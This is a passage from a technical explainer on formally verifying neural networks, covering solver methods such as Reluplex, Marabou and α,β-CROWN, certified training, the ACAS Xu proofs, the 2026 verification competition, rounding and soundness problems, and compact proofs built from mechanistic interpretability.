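If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h1 to equal z. If d = 0, the first and third force it to be 0. The verifier then adds the opposite of the requirement, y > 2.5, and the solver searches for values that satisfy every constraint, which would be a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist, the requirement holds for every input, so the method is sound and complete.

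These solvers usually begin by letting d be a fraction. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2·h1 ≤ z + 2, or h1 ≤ 0.5·z + 1, which is the upper line from before. The solver therefore starts from the same bound of 3 and has to branch on the switches to improve it. The 2s in the constraints come from the bounds on z, so those bounds need to be tight. A loose bound of 1,000 in place of 2 would give the line 0.5·z + 500, which is too high to be useful.

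Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, took another route. Their algorithm belongs to the family of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear constraints:

1. Give each hidden unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and add the opposite of the requirement.
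2. Use simplex to find values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs for the moment.
3. If some unit's two variables don't match, change one of them so that they do, and then repair any linear constraint that this breaks.
4. If the same unit needs repairing too often (five times in the experiments), split on its sign.
5. Stop when everything matches, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch ends in a contradiction, which gives a proof.

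For example, Reluplex can search a network with one input x and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. It sets the output to 0.5, which forces the first hidden unit's output to 0.5 while its input is still 0. Raising that input to 0.5 repairs the mismatch and forces x to 0.5. All the constraints now hold, so the search ends without a split.

Katz and colleagues proved that the algorithm is sound and complete, although strictly the proof doesn't cover their program, which used ordinary rounded arithmetic. They also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three, two general SMT solvers solved two each, and another two solved none. All eight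 queries had a solution, so the comparison tested how well the programs find counterexamples, not how well they prove that none exist. The encoding for Gurobi also used a very large constant where the example above has 2, which may partly explain Gurobi's poor result.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but has changed a good deal since. The version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) adds up how far all the ReLU units are from matching and tries to reduce the total to zero. If that fails, it splits on the unit with the largest effect on the total. At each new stage of the search, it also calculates linear bounds of the CROWN and DeepPoly kind, which often settle the signs of further units without a split. Researchers also used Marabou to check whether users of a computing cluster could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs,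 when a neural network does the scheduling. Marabou proved that they could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but found that in some cases they could.

Marabou can also write out its proof for someone else to check. The proof lists the splits and, for each final case, gives a combination of equations that contradicts the bounds. In the example's case with both units active, the network's equation is y − 2·x1 = 0. But a counterexample would need y > 2.5, and x1 is at most 1, so y − 2·x1 would have to be more than 0.5. Anyone can check that arithmetic without trusting the program that found it, as a certificate requires. As of the 2024 description, this mode worked with only some of Marabou's features, and not with its parallel search.

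### How α,β-CROWN combines these methods

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines nearly all of these ideas. Its developers describe it in the competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It first calculates linear bounds, then improves them for both the intermediate layers and the output by adjusting the slopes α. If these bounds don't settle whether the property holds, it starts branch and bound. For smaller networks, it can instead pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver, which benefits from tight bounds.

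The β in the name deals with a problem that splitting creates. Each split adds a condition, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, which plain bound propagation cannot fully use. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on y in the case where both units are active, so that y = 2·x1. Over the whole square of inputs, 2·x1 can be as low as −2. But this case contains only inputs for which x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, and for those y can't be negative. The verifier can use the two conditions by subtracting a multiple of each:

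y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

This holds for any nonnegative β1 and β2, because it only subtracts amounts that are at least 0. With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0, the correct lower bound. In a large network, the verifier uses gradient methods to search for good values of β, as it does for the slopes.

Earlier verifiers handled split conditions with a linear programming solver, which is slow and hard to run in parallel. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast, and they can work on many cases of the search at once. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) found that bound propagation on GPUs made branch and bound up to 1,000 times faster than versions based on linear programming. If the search is stopped early, the bound is still sound but looser.

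### Bounds on several units together

Adjusting lines for one unit at a time can only go so far. In the example, the best bound that such lines can give without splitting is 3. A constraint that covers both units does better:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

Checking the four cases confirms that this constraint holds everywhere on the square. For example, when both units are active, it becomes 2·x1 ≤ x1 + 1, which is true because x1 is at most 1. Adding the two single-unit lines gave only h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2. The joint constraint lowers the bound from 3 to 2 and proves the requirement without splitting.

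Finding such constraints takes a lot of computation. Checking this one meant examining every combination of the two units' signs, and a large network has too many groups of units to treat them all this way. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore calculate joint bounds only for a small set of units. They choose these units with the rules that decide where to split, which are already designed to find units with loose bounds. Adding the method to Marabou solved 49% more queries on networks that classify handwritten digits and reduced the running time by 17%.

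Cutting planes serve the same purpose. They come from integer programming, where a cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes some fractional solutions without removing any integer ones. α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. GCP-CROWN allows general cutting planes in bound propagation, and BICCOS derives new ones from the branch-and-bound search. For example, if the search has shown that no violation is possible with a certain combination of signs, a cut can exclude that combination from the remaining cases. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites more recent work, including Clip-and-Verify (2025), which uses linear constraints to trim the region that each case has to cover. All these methods take more time to compute each bound but may reduce the number of splits, so whether they save time overall depends on the network.

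### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Verification has progressed through better algorithms, and also because developers can train networks to be easy to verify. Adversarial training, the usual way to make an image classifier robust, attacks the network at every step and teaches it to answer correctly on the altered images. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are very hard to verify.

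For each training image, certified training calculates bounds on the score that each category can receive under all permitted changes. It then adjusts the weights to raise the correct category's lowest possible score above the highest possible score of every other category. If this succeeds, the bounds prove that the network classifies that image correctly under every permitted change.

Surprisingly, plain intervals work better for training than the tighter linear bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their smoothness, since tighter bounds change abruptly with the weights and are harder to optimise. But training on intervals alone makes a network too cautious and lowers its ordinary accuracy. The best current methods therefore train mostly on attacks, give intervals a small share of the objective, and leave the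 final proof to branch and bound.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report some of the best results so far. They first train a network on attacks, then use it as a teacher for a second network of the same design, which also learns from interval bounds. The table compares teacher and student. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. The permitted change applies to each number in the image separately, and a change of 2/255 is two steps on the brightness scale.

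| Images and permitted change | Teacher: accuracy | Teacher: correct under attack | Student: accuracy | Student: correct under attack | Student: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

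Making the proofs possible lowered accuracy by almost nothing on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it lowered ordinary accuracy by nine percentage points for the smaller change and 20 for the larger one. The teachers were already somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks because they were trained to resist attacks, so the loss compared with an ordinary network is larger still. De Palma's similar method correctly classified 28.6% of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with proofs for 14.1% of the photographs. The teacher's accuracy was about 40%.

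In return, the certifier knows far more. As with the distance to the nearest error, attacks give an upper limit on the share of truly robust images and proofs give a lower limit. For the student on CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, the true share must lie between 65.1% and 68.4%. For the teacher, it could be almost anything up to 72.4%, because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, but De Palma tried 500 with comparable teachers and another verifier, and got proofs for 1.2% of them on CIFAR-10 with the smaller change. On TinyImageNet the figure was 17.4%, so a verifier can sometimes prove robustness for networks trained only on attacks.

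As Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on intervals, ordinary accuracy rose. The share of images with proofs also rose at first, but it collapsed once the weight fell below a certain point. The mixture still improved on training with intervals alone, which in the same study gave 67.5% accuracy and proofs for 56.0% of images on CIFAR-10 with the smaller change.

Proving a property of a network doesn't show that the network is good. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. They also describe a way to see which parts of an image a proof relies on. For networks with ordinary training, the proofs relied on features that make no sense to a person. Certified training removed these features, but also some meaningful ones.

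### The ACAS Xu networks

The image results are proofs about images close to particular test images. A proof about all images of, say, a pedestrian would be more useful, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. The task is easier when each input has a physical meaning, which is one reason the most famous case of neural network verification comes from aviation.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

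Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Earlier certification work on this family of systems relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

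Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear" | 42 | proved for all |
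| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never advise "clear" | 42 | proved for all |
| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: advise strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: advise "clear" | 1 | proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice weak left: advise "clear" or weak left | 1 | counterexample |
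| 9. Intruder nearby, last advice weak right: advise strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: advise "clear" | 1 | proved |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network on average, while property 6 took 50 hours for a single network. The average search depth never exceeded 69 splits, although each network has 300 units to split on.

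The researchers decided that the counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable and that the fault lay in the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. Checking property 8 exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already shown the same disagreement, so here the proof method did not find a fault that testing had missed.

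The proofs establish what no number of simulated encounters could, but their scope is narrow. Property 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at close to 1,000 feet per second or faster. Proving that the advice is never "clear" in these cases also does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other.

The team also tested whether small input changes could alter one network's advice in five arbitrary situations. In three of them, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input could alter the advice. In the other two, it found changes of 0.05 or less that altered it. Checking larger changes took much longer. In one situation, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

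## How far the proofs scale and how far they can be trusted

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, while modern image classifiers have millions of weights and language models have billions. Better algorithms can verify larger networks than before, but computer scientists have good reason to think that no algorithm can verify every network quickly.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, as one can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

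The proof starts from a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". A verifier could answer this question if someone encoded the list as a network:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true.
2. Add one hidden unit per clause that equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b or not c" this is ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 only when a and b are 0 and c is 1.
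3. Add two hidden units per variable to calculate ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. Let the output y1 be 1 minus the sum of the clause units, and let y2 be the sum of the terms from step 3.

An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exists exactly when the clauses can all be true at once. The network is not much bigger than the list of clauses, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

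A counterexample is always short, but no one knows how to write a short proof that none exists. In the worst case, the proof has to go through exponentially many combinations of active and inactive units. Proof length matters for certification because a third party has to be able to check the evidence.

Methods such as CROWN stay fast by giving up completeness, which limits their precision. This limit is known as the convex relaxation barrier. The methods replace the ReLU curve with a convex region around it, and even the smallest such region, a triangle, includes outputs the unit can't produce. For the small example network, a method that treats the units separately therefore can't get a bound below 3, although the true maximum is 2. Only splitting or joint constraints on several units can lower the bound, and both take more computation.

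Loose bounds also get worse with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compared ordinary CROWN with a version that uses plain intervals for some intermediate layers. On a two-layer digit classifier, the results agreed to within a millionth. The lower bound was off by up to 5.6 on a four-layer classifier and by up to 792 on a six-layer one, which makes the six-layer bound useless.

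### What worst-case hardness means in practice

NP-completeness almost certainly rules out a method that is fast on every network, but it doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded α,β-CROWN's search trees on five small image classifiers. The reported tree sizes range from 163 to 2,535 subproblems, although splitting on only 20 units could produce over a million cases. A time limit stops a tree from growing, so such figures can understate the difficulty of the hardest problems.

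Verification tools can handle even networks built from 3-SAT formulas when the networks are small. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition encodes 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them.

How hard a network is to verify depends heavily on how it was trained. Ladner and colleagues report a test of the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six networks with certified training. It failed to finish 5% of the problems within 1,000 seconds each. The test included two CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, with a permitted change of 2/255. The verifier failed to finish 6.6% of the problems for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. The wider network was more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier proved robustness for fewer of them (60.3% against 66.0%).

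How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the weights express the function. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. On a benchmark of 120 problems that included both the rewritten networks and their originals, the two best verifiers solved every problem, but four others solved fewer than half. A developer could presumably use the same trick to obstruct verification.

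### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the best public record of what verifiers can do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark should total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score a proportion of that.

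α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That share is flattering, since almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds without any splitting, solved 46%.

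The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 categories) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 (20%) |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 (11.5%) |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
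| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 (38.5%) |
| Object detection | reduced YOLOv2 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 (8.3%) |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 (20%) |

In 2017, Reluplex needed 50 hours for one of the ACAS Xu properties. Three tools have now solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, but no tool proved anything on the traffic-sign networks.

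The designers chose the problems to be informative, so these shares don't estimate how much of a typical network's behaviour a verifier can prove. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that CROWN can verify alone. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded.

The competition also rewards correct answers whether or not the tool has a proof. If tools disagree, a valid counterexample decides the result, but if nobody finds one, a claim that the property holds counts as correct. SobolBox, a black-box tool, runs the network on well-spread inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and declares the property true if those are acceptable. Its developer says such answers are unsound, but 204 of them counted as correct, and the organisers marked only two of its results as incorrect. That is a good record for testing, but on a new network a certifier couldn't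 tell whether the next answer was wrong.

### Large networks and small sets of inputs

The winner solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. This doesn't show that size no longer matters, because there were so few problems and some of them allow changes to just one pixel. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a network with up to 7.4 million weights still recognises an object after the camera moves. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the typical movements are only a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

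Large networks are tractable when the input set is small, because most units then keep the same sign across the whole set. The amount of searching depends far more on the number of unstable units, whose sign can change within the set, than on the number of weights. Widening the input set makes more units unstable, so proofs over a system's whole range of operation tend to involve small networks. In the cersyve benchmark, the verifier has to prove that a safety condition holds in every state of a controlled system. The best tools solved all 12 problems, but these networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights.

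Memory is a second limit. A GPU normally has to hold the weights and all the coefficients of the linear bounds at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes. They divided the weights between two GPUs and got exactly the same bounds with 34–39% less peak memory on wide networks. Dividing the weights helps less during branch and bound, because the adjustable slopes for each unit took up more memory than the weights.

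When exact analysis takes too long, some verification tools use sampling instead. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee. It works for any architecture and takes about as long as running the network on those samples. This may be useful, but it is the same kind of statistical guarantee that black-box testing already provides.

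### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply activations together and apply an exponential function to calculate how much each token (a word or part of one) draws on the others. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The winning tool still failed to solve two fifths of the problems on these networks, even though the problems involved changes of only one brightness step per pixel.

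Text also makes the specification harder to write. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a black-box verifier may have to try every sequence in the input set, so a proof is feasible only if that set has a compact description, such as a grammar.

GPT-2, from 2019, appears to be the largest language model with a published result of this kind. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives certificates for the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. The certificates allow small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 per number amount to 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. A certificate of this size therefore covers only the original prompt and nearby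 points that don't correspond to any text.

The whole-network results are also not quite proofs. The method approximates several layers by a linear function and needs a limit on the error. A strict limit is available, but in a test on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times larger than an estimate from samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the sampled estimate, doubled for safety in GPT-2's case. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but the results still depend on the assumption that unsampled points behave like the sampled ones.

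Their results for GPT-2's first layer need no sampled estimate. Earlier research had identified two attention heads (units of an attention layer) in that layer that look back to the first appearance of a repeated name. For embedding changes of up to 0.0005, the method proved that one head keeps its main target in all 60 test sentences, but it could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. At 0.002, it failed for both heads. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, it certified 41% of attention targets, while a search for failures suggested that up to 91% were stable. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

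*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids approximation by checking a GPT-2-sized circuit on a fixed list of prompts, one at a time and in exact arithmetic. This method is rigorous, but it gives no guarantee for prompts outside the list.

Most guarantees for current language models, which are thousands of times larger than GPT-2, do not cover the network itself. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists guarantees based on filters placed around a model, statistical statements about a distribution of prompts, and monitors that check a model's actions as it runs. The same limitation appears on a small scale in the competition's sentence classifiers, where a language model turns each sentence into numbers and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies them. The proofs cover only the classifying network, not the language model.

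### How a proof can be wrong about the deployed network

Most verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of additions varies between processors and software libraries, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on two machines. A property proved with a very small margin can therefore fail in the deployed program.

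The competition had to change its rules because of this. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose an output y must stay at or below 2.5 and its true maximum is exactly 2.5. One tool could prove this correctly while another claimed to refute it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both answers would count.

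In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks, and the counterexample was valid if the output broke the requirement. If the output broke it only when allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software.

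Rounding the weights themselves is a larger change. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, but the proof may cover only the original weights. Tumlin and colleagues deal with this by proving a property for every set of weights within a given distance of the originals. For rounding errors equivalent to 8 bits in one layer of a digit classifier, they proved that 69 of 100 images keep their label. An earlier method proved this for 13. Their analysis doesn't yet model the integer arithmetic such a network would use when it runs.

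Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools produced at least one incorrect result in the competition's main track, where failing to supply a valid counterexample also counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate had 955, after a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Anyone can catch a bug like Agate's by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a false claim of proof is much harder to detect if nobody knows the right answer.

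SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks in which its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that claims to have proved a property with a planted counterexample must be wrong. On the benchmark's 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, gave 14 proofs and had its only incorrect result. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT found 13 and had eight incorrect results. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard gradient attack to find failures, found none. These networks are artificial, but they show that a network can pass a routine attack and still have failures that analysis of the weights can find.

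The vision-transformer benchmark has no such safeguard. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The designers had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and they warn that this version may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its 200 results here may be right, but they received full points without anyone checking them.

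Who wrote the verifier may matter too. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its second place with no incorrect results is impressive, but a certifier may reasonably want more evidence than that before trusting any large program, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Proofs that another program can check

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues write in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* that verifying the verifier would be close to infeasible, and that an attacker might deliberately exploit its errors. The verifier can instead write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. The certifier then has to trust only the checker.

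Marabou can write such proofs for ReLU networks, and each final case in them contains only linear equations and bounds. The equations have the form A·x = 0, where x lists all the network's variables and A is a table of coefficients. For such a case, a version of the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear systems, states that exactly one of the following is true:

- some x within the bounds satisfies all the equations, or
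- there is a list of multipliers w, one for each equation, that makes w·A·x negative for every x within the bounds.

Any solution would make w·A·x equal to 0, so if the bounds on the variables rule out 0 for some w, that w proves that the case has no solution. Marabou gets w as a by-product of its search. In the small network's case with both units active, a multiplier of −1 for the equation y − 2·x1 = 0 is enough. A counterexample would need y > 2.5, and x1 is at most 1, so 2·x1 − y would be less than −0.5. Finding such multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

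Marabou's original proof checker was an ordinary C++ program that was itself subject to rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the constraints have no solution. On average it took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. A certifier could easily wait that long for a network that takes minutes to verify, but for a proof with millions of cases, the checker would have to go through all of them.

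The checker starts from a list of constraints, so someone still has to make sure that they describe the right network and requirement. Exact arithmetic makes the proof reliable but doesn't remove the rounding in the deployed network. For the proof to cover that network, the verifier has to include rounding errors in its bounds. PyRAT's developers say their tool does this on ordinary processors, but they don't say the same of its faster GPU mode.

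The competition doesn't yet require checkable proofs, so its results mainly measure how many answers the tools can produce. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

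## Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

The verifiers described so far use a network's weights but no explanation of how the network reaches its answers. A proof that uses such an explanation can cover many inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned.

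The theorem is a lower bound on the average score over all inputs, such as "the network is right on at least 95% of them". The proof has two parts:

1. A program that takes any set of weights for the given design and calculates a number.
2. A mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy.

The explanation of the network guides the design of the program, but the argument holds even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation only lowers the bound, so a certifier doesn't have to trust it. The complete proof is the argument plus a record of the program's run. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

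Two proofs about a network's accuracy require no knowledge of how it works. Accuracy is always at least 0%, which takes no computation to show, and running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is enormously long. Running it on half the inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 50%. An explanation of how the network works helps if it gives a better bound than running the network on some of the inputs, for the same amount of computation.

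### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no ReLU units and about 8,300 weights. The 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible inputs are few enough to try them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks all use roughly the same method. The attention head gives each number a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input contains 60 and 57, the 60 gets about 40 times as much weight as the 57, so the network outputs 60. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output both have little effect.

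The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations. A much shorter one, which the paper calls cubic, replaces each input with simpler ones. Take the input (5, 20, 60, 12) and some wrong answer t. Let w(x) be the attention weight of the number x before the head scales the weights to add up to 1. Let g(x) be the advantage that copying x gives to t over 60, plus the fixed advantage from the direct path. Ignoring order for the moment, t beats 60 only if

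w(5)·g(5) + w(20)·g(20) + w(60)·g(60) + w(12)·g(12) > 0

This sum is the average of the sums for (5, 5, 60, 12) and (20, 20, 60, 12). If the network answers both of those correctly, both sums are negative for every t, so it must answer the original input correctly too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 possible numbers), however long the input is.

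This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and certifies 95.3% accuracy. The other 4.7% is about 790,000 inputs. The network gets only about 13,000 of these wrong, and the rest are uncertified because the bound is too loose.

Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They treat all numbers well below the maximum alike, because those get little attention, and they bound different parts of the network separately. Separate bounds have the same weakness as interval bounds, because they assume that the worst cases of two parts occur together, which may never happen. The proofs reduce this loss by moving the average effect from one part to the other before bounding them. Without this step, the third proof in the table certifies only 34.9%.

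| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | separate paths, order nearly irrelevant | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also treats small numbers alike | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | also reduces attention to its main pattern | 2^22 (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | also avoids multiplying out the leftover attention | 2^21 (2 million) | 31.6% |

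Going from brute force to the cubic proof loses less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof 16 times shorter but loses 25 points. The last two proofs reduce work only in the attention calculation, which is too small a part of these networks to noticeably reduce the total.

The cubic proof saves more computation on longer inputs. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes 2^29 operations, finishes in under two minutes and certifies an accuracy of at least 88.4% on average.

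Gross and colleagues used sampling to find the true accuracy on these inputs, about 99.5%, which complicates the case against testing. When the input distribution is known, ten thousand random inputs give a much tighter figure than the proof, with only a small chance of error. But the proof establishes the right answer for every input in the cases it covers, which sampling can't do. In *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the paper's lead author, Jason Gross, told Filan (2025) that a certifier can give dangerous groups of inputs more weight without a new proof strategy, because the proof bounds the worst case within each group, though the bound may get much worse.

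### The unexplained remainder

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is whatever the explanation leaves out. In these networks, a 64-by-64 table determines how much attention each input number gets. One pattern in the table, "larger numbers get more", is about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like random noise and seems to do nothing useful, but it isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it never changes the answer.

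The table is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them out shows that the remainder is small, but the shortest proofs are designed to avoid that multiplication. Instead approximating each matrix by its main pattern, and assuming that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way, gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too large. The resulting certificate is vacuous, meaning it establishes nothing useful about the network's accuracy.

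A hundred errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 5, a proof that assumes the worst case fails even though the network is almost always right.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper discussed below, writes the error bound after layer l as

e(l) ≤ K·e(l−1) + new error in layer l

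where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 10, an initial error of 0.001 can become 10 after four layers, even if no layer adds any error of its own. Real errors rarely grow this fast, but the proof needs a reason why they don't. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying out the matrices no longer provides one, because the result depends on which units are active.

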